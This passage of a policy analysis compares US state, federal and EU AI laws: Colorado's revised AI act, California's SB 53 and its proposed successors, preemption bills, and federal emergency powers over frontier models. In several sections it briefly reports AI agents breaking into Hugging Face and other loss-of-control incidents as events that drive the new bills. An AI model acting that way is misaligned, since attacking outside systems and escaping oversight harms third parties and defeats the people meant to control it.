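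Deployers owed the same care. According to HR Dive, they also had to run a risk-management programme, tell people when they used AI, and publish a statement about their systems. They had to assess each system's impact every year, and again within 90 days of a modification. A deployer that discovered discrimination had 90 days to report it to the state's Attorney General, according to a summary from the New Mexico Legislature. A company that met all these specific duties was presumed to have used reasonable care, though the state could try to prove otherwise.

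When Polis signed the bill, he urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, according to Workforce Bulletin's *Colorado's Historic SB 24-205 Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with AI*. They first delayed its start from February to 30 June 2026. Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026 while a legal challenge continued. Polis signed the replacement on 14 May. No company ever had to comply with the 2024 law, so there is no evidence of what it would have cost or prevented.

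### What replaced it

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies from 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a lawsuit by xAI could delay it. The new law covers technology that "materially influences" decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential public services.

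| Duty | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Developers and deployers | None |
| Impact assessments | Every year and after modifications | None |
| Information from developer to deployer | Yes | Yes, including known limitations and how to review the output |
| Notice that a system is in use | Yes | Yes, but a prominent public notice is enough |
| After an unfavourable decision | Reasons, correction of data and an appeal | An explanation within 30 days, correction of data and human review where "commercially reasonable" |

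Only the Attorney General can enforce these duties. The maximum penalty is $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Until 2030, a company normally gets 60 days to correct a violation before the state can sue, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly.

Suppose a landlord rejects a tenant because a screening program gave her a low score. Under the new law, the landlord must explain the program's role, and the tenant can correct a false eviction record and ask a person to reconsider. This helps if her data are wrong, but if the program is unfair to disabled tenants in general, she will probably never find out, because nobody has to test for that. The 2024 law would have required landlords other than small businesses to assess that risk.

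Discrimination itself remains illegal. The new law divides fault between the developer and the deployer, and it voids contract terms that shift one company's liability for its own discrimination to the other.

Colorado's revision resembles California's move from SB 1047 to SB 53. In both states, legislators dropped a duty of reasonable care and kept mainly duties to provide information. Colorado also kept one clearly prescriptive duty, human review, though the qualifier "commercially reasonable" could weaken it considerably.

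### How these laws differ from SB 53

| | SB 53 | EU high-risk rules | Colorado, 2024 | Colorado, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Frontier developers | Providers and deployers | Developers and deployers | Developers and deployers |
| What triggers them | Training compute, plus revenue for the heavier duties | A listed use | A substantial role in an important decision | Material influence on an important decision |
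| Harm addressed | Catastrophes | Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights | Discrimination | Unexplained or mistaken decisions |
| Firms covered (rough guess) | Five to ten with full duties | Thousands | Thousands | Thousands |
| Does the state set the standard? | No | Yes, in general terms | Yes, reasonable care | Only for notices and human review |

A regulator can't inspect thousands of employers and landlords the way it can read ten safety frameworks. Colorado's legislature gave the Attorney General's department $46,190 for the first budget year, assuming the law would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. An early version of SB 53 was estimated to need eight staff, even though it covered far fewer companies. Colorado will therefore have to rely heavily on complaints, which the people affected can make only if they know something went wrong.

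A state can also have both kinds of law, as California does. Its rules on automated decisions, made under its privacy law, take effect on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that they apply only when technology substantially replaces human judgement, and only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue. These businesses must generally let people opt out or appeal to a person.

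### A hospital buys a triage tool

Suppose a company with 30 employees builds a triage tool on a frontier model it accesses over the internet. The tool reads nurses' notes and vital signs in an emergency department and ranks patients by urgency. It tends to underrate the urgency of heart attacks in women because the data used to adapt it came mostly from men, and a woman dies while waiting.

SB 53 requires the model developer to publish its framework and a report on the model, but neither document has to mention triage. The developer doesn't have to report the death, because one death is far below the threshold for a catastrophic risk and the developer has not lost control of the model. The tool maker and the hospital have no duties under SB 53.

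In the EU, the tool is high-risk, but which annex of the AI Act covers it depends on whether it is a medical device. According to the European Commission, a tool that sorts patients without assessing them clinically comes under Annex III. This one interprets symptoms, so it is probably a device. Devices in roughly class IIa and above need an independent assessor and are high-risk under Annex I, according to the lawyer Nils Lölfing, quoted in *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* (Eglovitch, 2026). From August 2028, the maker will have to meet the AI Act's requirements on top of existing device law.

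The data-governance rule directly addresses the fault in this example by requiring the maker to check whether its data represent women well enough. The model developer must give the maker the information and technical access it needs, under a written agreement. The European Parliament and Council have made breaches of this duty subject to fines.

If the maker sells the tool before August 2028 and does not significantly change its design afterwards, the tool may be exempt from the new rules for a time. But developers replace frontier models often, and moving the tool to a new model would probably count as a significant change.

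| Regime | Model developer | Tool maker | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Framework and model report, with nothing on triage | Nothing | Nothing |
| EU, from August 2028 | General-purpose model duties; information and access for the tool maker | All the provider's duties, with an outside assessment | Trained oversight, monitoring and logs |
| Colorado, 2024 law | Probably nothing, unless it intended the model for such decisions | Probably reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Exempt if a clinician must act on the ranking |
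| Colorado, 2026 law | Probably nothing | Probably exempt | A general notice that it uses advanced technology |

Colorado's new law requires little in health care, even though it lists health care among the decisions it covers. It exempts most health-care providers subject to HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, along with companies that work for them and devices that the US Food and Drug Administration oversees. A company also doesn't count as a developer if its model becomes part of a tool without its knowledge. The law's duties would still apply in full if a hospital subject to HIPAA used AI to rank applicants for nursing jobs.

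Despite the exemptions, federal device rules may apply to the tool, and the woman's family could still sue. But SB 53 and Colorado's new law would not require anyone in this example to look for the fault before the tool reached patients.

### What broad rules cost

The best-known cost estimates date from 2021, when the AI Act was still a proposal. A study for the Commission, led by Andrea Renda of the Brussels think tank CEPS, estimated that compliance would add about €29,000, or 17%, to the cost of a €170,000 AI system for a company with none of the required practices in place. The Commission's own assessment put the supplier's cost lower, at €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to verify compliance.

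The CEPS study also estimated that setting up a quality management system, a set of internal procedures for meeting the rules, would cost a company €193,000 to €330,000. Maintaining it would cost about €71,000 a year.

In *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021), Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposal, estimated that the act would cost €31 billion over five years. He estimated that a small business deploying a high-risk system could pay up to €400,000. Researchers from the CEPS study replied that the 17% figure applied only to high-risk systems, a small minority of all AI, and only to companies that did not already meet any of the requirements.

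The reply seems right about the total, but €400,000 is not absurd for some firms. It is roughly the highest estimate for setting up a new quality system and maintaining it for a year. The Act requires only providers to have such a system, so a hospital that buys a triage tool would not pay for one. An established maker of medical devices already has one, but the 30-person company in the example might have to build one from scratch. The 2026 amendments let small and medium-sized firms use a simplified version, so the old estimates are too high for them.

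There is even less evidence about compliance costs in Colorado. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) complains that the state has published no quantitative analysis of what its rules will cost businesses. The complaint is reasonable because the law covers so many firms. If 10,000 organisations each spent only $5,000 a year on compliance, for example, the total would be $50 million, two and a half times the hypothetical $20 million used earlier for the whole frontier industry.

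### Small firms, vague terms and paperwork

Critics object most strongly to the number of small organisations that these laws affect. A landlord with twelve flats can't hire a compliance team the way a frontier developer with $500 million in revenue can. Zweifel-Keegan notes that Colorado's new law has no exemption for small firms and also applies to nonprofits. The state's 2024 law exempted many deployers with fewer than 50 employees from impact assessments and risk programmes.

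The key terms are also hard to apply. In Colorado, a system's output "materially influences" a decision if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. Suppose a manager reads 30 applications in the order a program ranked them, but says she ignored the ranking. She may not know whether it affected her choice. The Attorney General's draft rules of October 2026 include a presumption about material influence, which Crenshaw wants narrowed to match the statute. The privacy group EPIC and two other consumer organisations want stronger rules.

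The timetable adds to the uncertainty because Colorado's Attorney General has until 1 January 2027, the day businesses must start complying, to adopt rules on notices and human review. The Chamber asked for at least twelve months after the final rules, or else a grace period or staged dates. The state has said only that it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", and that promise isn't binding. The critics are right about the timetable, and Europe's experience supports them. In the Omnibus, EU legislators admitted that late standards and missing authorities had made the burden "heavier than expected".

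New York City offers some evidence on whether such laws work. Since 2023, it has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. The others may not have broken the law, because the city's rules leave employers to judge whether their tools play a large enough part in hiring decisions to be covered. Because thousands of firms can make that judgment privately, the law is very hard to enforce.

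### Harms that frontier laws leave out

Defenders of broad rules reply that automated decisions are already hurting people, while the catastrophes that SB 53 addresses have not happened. Their best evidence is a study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) of a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The program used each patient's predicted medical costs as a measure of need. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the program underestimated how sick Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the bias would raise the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

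SB 53 would not have revealed this. Patients would struggle to sue over a bias that nobody has measured, even though, as critics point out, discrimination was already illegal.

Colorado's new law would not have helped much either, even without its health-care exemptions. Each patient could have learned that a program had influenced the decision and asked a person to review it, but a reviewer looking at one file would have seen a sensible score based on accurate data. The bias became visible only when researchers compared the scores of thousands of patients with their actual health. Impact assessments and Europe's data rules require companies to look for this kind of pattern, so Colorado's legislature probably gave up the most useful part of its law when it removed the assessments. It could have kept them for large deployers and for companies that sell the same system to many customers, while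 exempting small deployers such as the landlord with twelve flats.

Laws on high-risk uses of AI can miss harm that happens outside those uses. Neither Colorado's laws nor the EU's high-risk rules would have applied when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, because nobody was using the agents to make decisions about jobs, loans or patients.

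## State and federal law: whether disclosure is a minimum or a maximum

A state that finds disclosure too weak can pass stricter rules only if federal law allows it. Congress can override state law, which lawyers call preemption, or leave states room to do more. The health-privacy law HIPAA, for example, sets a minimum and lets states protect medical records more strictly. Other federal laws set a maximum and bar states from adding anything. If Congress adopted duties like SB 53's, states could require more only if Congress made those duties a minimum.

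The usual argument for a ceiling is that companies can't follow fifty different laws at a reasonable cost. This problem is still mostly in the future, because a developer that writes its framework to New York's wording, reports incidents within 72 hours and hires an auditor for Illinois will satisfy most of what the three states require. But state laws are likely to differ more as they become stricter, so the argument is stronger now than it was in 2025.

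The argument for making federal disclosure requirements a minimum is that states can correct their mistakes quickly. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that SB 53's definition of a reportable incident was too narrow, and a California legislator introduced a bill to widen it less than five months later.

### Federal executive action

President Trump's executive order of December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy and for action against "onerous" state laws. A president can't repeal a state statute, so the order relied on indirect pressure. It directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. States with laws on that list could lose some federal broadband money.

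The order names Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination as an example of a bad state law, but doesn't name SB 53. It also directs the Commerce Department to look for laws that may force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, so the administration could consider a disclosure requirement itself to be too much regulation.

In its March 2026 legislative recommendations, the White House asked Congress to preempt state laws that place undue burdens on AI, argued that states should not regulate model development, and opposed creating a new federal rulemaking body for AI. If Congress had enacted only these recommendations, the duties in SB 53 would probably have disappeared without a replacement.

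Trump signed another order at the start of June. It set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). These reviews may tell officials something useful about a model, but they have the same weakness as the Seoul commitments, because a developer with bad news can decline to take part.

### Two preemption clauses

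Representatives Obernolte and Trahan have proposed two different limits on state AI laws. Their June draft, the Great American AI Act, would displace state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Section 9 of their July bill, the FRONTIER Act, has no end date but covers only disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting.

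| State rule | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act, section 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Frameworks, model reports, audits and incident reports in California, New York and Illinois | Displaced | Displaced |
| SB 53's protection of whistleblowers | Probably displaced, with a federal replacement | Probably kept |
| California's AB 2013, on summaries of training data | Displaced | Probably kept |
| California's SB 942, on watermarks in AI-generated media | Partly displaced | Probably kept |
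| Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions | Mostly kept | Kept |
| A limit on the computing a developer may use for research | Displaced | Probably kept |

*Frequently Asked Questions*, from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, describes the June draft as "federalizing" the three frontier laws and preempting AB 2013 and part of SB 942. Roll Call found no distinction in the draft between federalizing and preempting. Either way, the state rules would stop applying, though state attorneys general could help enforce the federal rules.

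Trahan's office compares this arrangement to the Clean Air Act, under which states help enforce federal limits on factories. But that act also generally lets states set stricter limits, which the draft would forbid for model development.

Section 9 is narrower, but its wording is ambiguous. The U.S. House text bars states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the three subjects. If "new" means later than the federal act, SB 53 would survive. The drafters probably didn't intend that, since Rep. Trahan's office writes that the clause is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, but a court would start from the text. Deleting "new" would remove the ambiguity.

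Section 9's limit on state incident reporting is also broader than the federal duty that would replace it. Developers would have to report incidents involving frontier models to the Commerce Department, but states could not require reports about incidents involving "an AI model" of any size. This might block a state from requiring a small company to report each time its medical chatbot gave an adult dangerous advice, without putting a federal requirement in its place. The state could argue for a narrower reading because the heading refers to "frontier AI incident reporting".

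Section 9 would apply as soon as the bill became law, but large developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks. California could therefore lose its power to enforce a framework months before any federal official gained that power. Delaying section 9 until the federal duties begin would impose no new burden on developers.

### Objections in both parties

Preemption has divided both parties before. In 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a larger package, after opposition from state lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans (eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*). Many of these Republicans were defending states' right to govern themselves and did not necessarily want strict AI laws.

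The June draft revived the dispute. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that state AI laws now serve as a minimum and that the draft would turn them into a federal maximum, Roll Call reported. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked that the draft addressed catastrophic risk and loss of control, but thought it offered too little to justify preemption. He thought a national standard should protect at least as much as it preempts.

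Steinhauser's test is a good one, and the two proposals perform differently on it. The draft would have displaced state laws on training data and watermarks, but its own watermark standards were voluntary and it did not require training-data summaries from smaller developers. The FRONTIER Act mainly displaces state rules on subjects it regulates itself, and several of its rules are stricter than the states'. The Act is weaker than the draft on duration, because its federal ceiling has no end date and Congress would have to keep it current. The draft would have forced Congress to return to the subject after three years.

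Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House has been sceptical of strict requirements on companies. Carson objects to losing the state laws, while the White House objects to what Congress would put in their place. A bill that trades new federal duties for preemption can therefore lose votes on both sides.

The FRONTIER Act has sponsors from both parties, three Republicans and three Democrats. Their statements in Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) show that they disagree about its purpose. Scott Franklin, a Republican, likes that it spares smaller companies "unnecessary federal red tape". Scott Peters, a Democrat, prefers it to a "fifty-state patchwork". Suhas Subramanyam, also a Democrat, calls it "only the first step", but section 9 would stop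 states from going further on the subjects it covers unless Congress acted again.

The bill has made little progress. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee on 23 July, the day it was introduced, and lists nothing after that. The bill will lapse unless it becomes law before a new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. The wider June draft was never formally introduced.

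### Compelled speech

Courts can also block a disclosure law under the First Amendment. The leading precedent for California is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). A state law, AB 587, required large social media companies to report twice a year on how they moderated content, including whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism and disinformation. X Corp., which owns the social network X, sued. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, held that these reports probably violated the First Amendment because they made a company give its opinion on contested political questions. California later settled and agreed not to enforce that part of the law.

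Courts are gentler on duties to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information, which describes only some of what SB 53 requires:

- A model's release date, languages and intended uses are plain facts, and a challenge to them would probably fail.
- So are the date and description of an incident, although whether the incident "demonstrates" a higher catastrophic risk is a judgement.
- A company's account of which capabilities could cause a catastrophe, and how it manages them, is partly opinion. This is the most exposed part of the law.

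A second Ninth Circuit decision from 2024, *NetChoice v. Bonta*, may threaten SB 53 more than the first. The case concerned a California children's privacy law that required online businesses to write reports assessing whether their services could expose children to harmful content. The state pointed out that the reports were confidential, but the court held that the First Amendment still applied. A developer could use the same reasoning to challenge SB 53's requirement that it send summaries of internal risk to California's emergency office.

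California would have a decent answer, because both decisions concerned judgements about what people may say or see online, whereas SB 53 concerns deaths, injuries and property damage. Companies in other industries have to assess the physical dangers of what they make. SB 53 also leaves developers free to write that they consider a risk remote. But a court may regard catastrophic AI risk as a controversial idea, and may decide that asking a company to describe its plans for that risk amounts to asking it to accept the idea.

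No developer appears to have sued over SB 53. The closest case is xAI's challenge to AB 2013, California's law on training data disclosure. A district court refused to block the law, and California has asked the Ninth Circuit to uphold that decision, arguing that transparency serves "an important governmental interest" (Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*). A broad ruling for xAI would encourage a suit against SB 53, but a ruling for the state would do less to protect SB 53 because a summary of training data is more factual than a safety framework.

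Leading developers also have practical reasons not to sue. Most published frameworks before the law required them, so they would find it awkward to argue in court that describing their safety plans is too great a burden. They may become more willing to sue if states start to prescribe what frameworks must contain. The First Amendment also binds Congress, so a federal disclosure law would face the same challenge.

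### Federal emergency orders

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act goes beyond disclosure. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model's development, release or internal use if the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order could cover all use or only some. For example, the Secretary could let a company keep testing a model, but only on computers with no route to the internet.

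The procedure has two stages. Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March, on the basis of a preliminary judgement.

1. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, but the Secretary can skip this if the danger is too close.
2. The developer has until 11 March to ask for a hearing. If it asks on the last day, the Secretary must hold the hearing and decide by 10 April, and has to show adequate evidence for the order.
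3. The provisional order lapses on 15 April, after 45 days, unless a final order has replaced it. A final order needs a full written finding.
4. A final order lasts 90 days, in this case until 14 July at the latest. The Secretary can renew it only with a new finding based on the facts at that time.

Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. An order would also cover modified versions of the model and, by default, later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. The order would do little about weights a developer had already published, because it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them.

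These limits look reasonable for an emergency power, but two features deserve more debate. The first is the bill's definition of an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", where a catastrophic risk is any foreseeable and material risk of a disaster above the usual thresholds. Read literally, this includes a present risk of a disaster that may be far off. Several developers have reported that they could not rule out dangerous capabilities in a new model, so the Secretary might be able to claim an emergency at almost any time.

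The second is the limited role of the courts. Apart from constitutional claims, no judge could review a provisional order until a final one replaced it. A Secretary who wanted to hurt a company could stop its newest model for up to 45 days on a preliminary judgement, without the agreement of the new Under Secretary for AI Security. Quick review by a judge, even after the order took effect, would reduce this danger without slowing the response to a real emergency.

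Section 8 protects companies in one respect, because it would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over an informal threat, or an order under another law, that was based on such a risk.

### Newsom's order N-9-26

California has moved in the same direction. On 18 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026). Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, noted that the order revived the "kill switch" idea from SB 1047. The order sets deadlines for state agencies and calls for advice, but it places no duty on any developer.

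The deadlines concern two laws that Newsom had signed earlier that month. SB 813 lets the state certify independent verification organizations, and the Government Operations Agency must publish its criteria for certification by 1 May 2027. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, which the agency must set up by 1 December 2027.

Newsom also asked the agency to examine four possible changes to state law:

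- placing verification organizations inside large developers' laboratories
- independent verification of frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments
- a working means of shutting down each frontier model, which outsiders would test regularly
- a wider definition of critical safety incidents that covers recent losses of control

The agency's answer, published in November, went beyond the questions it was asked. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the agency recommends that the state, "not companies themselves", set baseline safety standards for all AI companies. It also recommends giving the state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors without human input.

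SB 53 rests on the idea that developers know best how to manage their risks and should write the rules. Fourteen months after signing it, Newsom was promoting a report that doesn't dispute developers' expertise but opposes letting them decide how much safety is enough. The report is only advisory, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so Governor-elect Xavier Becerra will decide whether to sign any bill that follows from it.

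### AB 1 and SB 27

Legislators introduced two such bills on 7 December 2026, the first day of the new legislative session. AB 1, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would rewrite SB 53 as the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act, or ASSURE Act. SB 27, by Senator Josh Becker, is called the Keeping Human Control of AI Act.

| | SB 53 today | AB 1 | SB 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a model is used or released | Follow the company's own framework | Assess and address catastrophic risks, including from self-improvement | The state may delay or limit in-house use of models that automate AI research |
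| Outside checks | None required | Evaluators assigned by the state work inside large developers | Independent verification of monthly reports |
| New information | Frameworks, model reports, incidents | Incidents within 24 hours, or one hour if lives are at imminent risk | How the company divides its computing between safety, research and customers |
| State power over models | None | Emergency orders to suspend training, use or release | Limits on computing for research, and a minimum share for safety |

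AB 1 responds to the failures of SB 53's first year. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) says AB 1 would cover the summer's loss-of-control incidents. Under the bill, if OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack on 16 July, it would have had to report it by 17 July, four days before it told the public. The state would also assign the evaluators, so a developer could not choose a lenient one, as Illinois's audit rules and the federal bill allow.

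The bill would also cover more companies. Its heaviest duties apply to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, so a laboratory with large investors and almost no sales could no longer avoid them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, adds that the compute threshold would fall to 10^25 operations, the level David Sacks attacked in a federal draft. The spending test partly addresses Sacks's complaint, since smaller firms above the compute threshold would have only the lighter duties.

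SB 27 is a different kind of law. Becker argues that AI capabilities "are outpacing our ability to control" them, and that competition keeps companies from slowing down. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, similarly said at the launch that companies know of basic safety practices but none will risk falling behind to adopt them (White, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). This resembles the best argument for mandatory disclosure, which is that a common rule removes the gain from behaving badly. But a disclosure rule puts very little burden on a careful company, while a cap on research could put it at a serious disadvantage if its competitors are somewhere else.

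Limits on research computing are also hard to design. Suppose the state allowed each developer to use at most half its computing for research. A company using 500,000 of its million chips for research would comply, while a rival using 90,000 of its 100,000 would not, despite doing less than a fifth as much research. The large company could also raise its research allowance by buying more chips for its customers. An absolute limit avoids these problems, but someone would have to choose the number and revise it often.

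A developer could also argue that California is regulating business beyond its borders, because much of the computing that SB 27 would limit may be in other states. The Supreme Court made such arguments harder to win in 2023, when it upheld California's rules on how farmers elsewhere raise pigs. But those rules applied only to pork sold in California, and in-house research need not involve any sale there.

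Attorney General Rob Bonta, Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsor both bills, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Mowshowitz lists several supporters at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, though they were speaking for themselves. One of them, known online as Roon, liked AB 1 but had doubts about limits set as a share of computing. Mowshowitz also endorses SB 27, though he says that a year earlier he would have feared the state would apply it badly or too aggressively. Microsoft has called for legal limits on the most dangerous capabilities and graduated safeguards on automated AI research. These proposals are close to the aims of both bills but do not amount to support for either.

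No organised opposition had appeared in the first days, but it probably will, because many companies opposed even SB 1047, which did not limit research computing. AB 1 seems the more likely of the two to pass, because most of it fixes flaws in duties that developers already have.

Congress could still suspend most of both bills for three years by passing the June draft's ban on state laws about model development. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would instead override AB 1's provisions on evaluators and 24-hour reports, and probably SB 27's monthly reports, because these concern audits and disclosure. It does not mention emergency orders or limits on computing, so California could probably keep them unless a court found that they conflicted with the federal scheme. The state might then have the power to halt a model but have to rely on federal incident reports, due within 72 hours, to learn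 when to use it.
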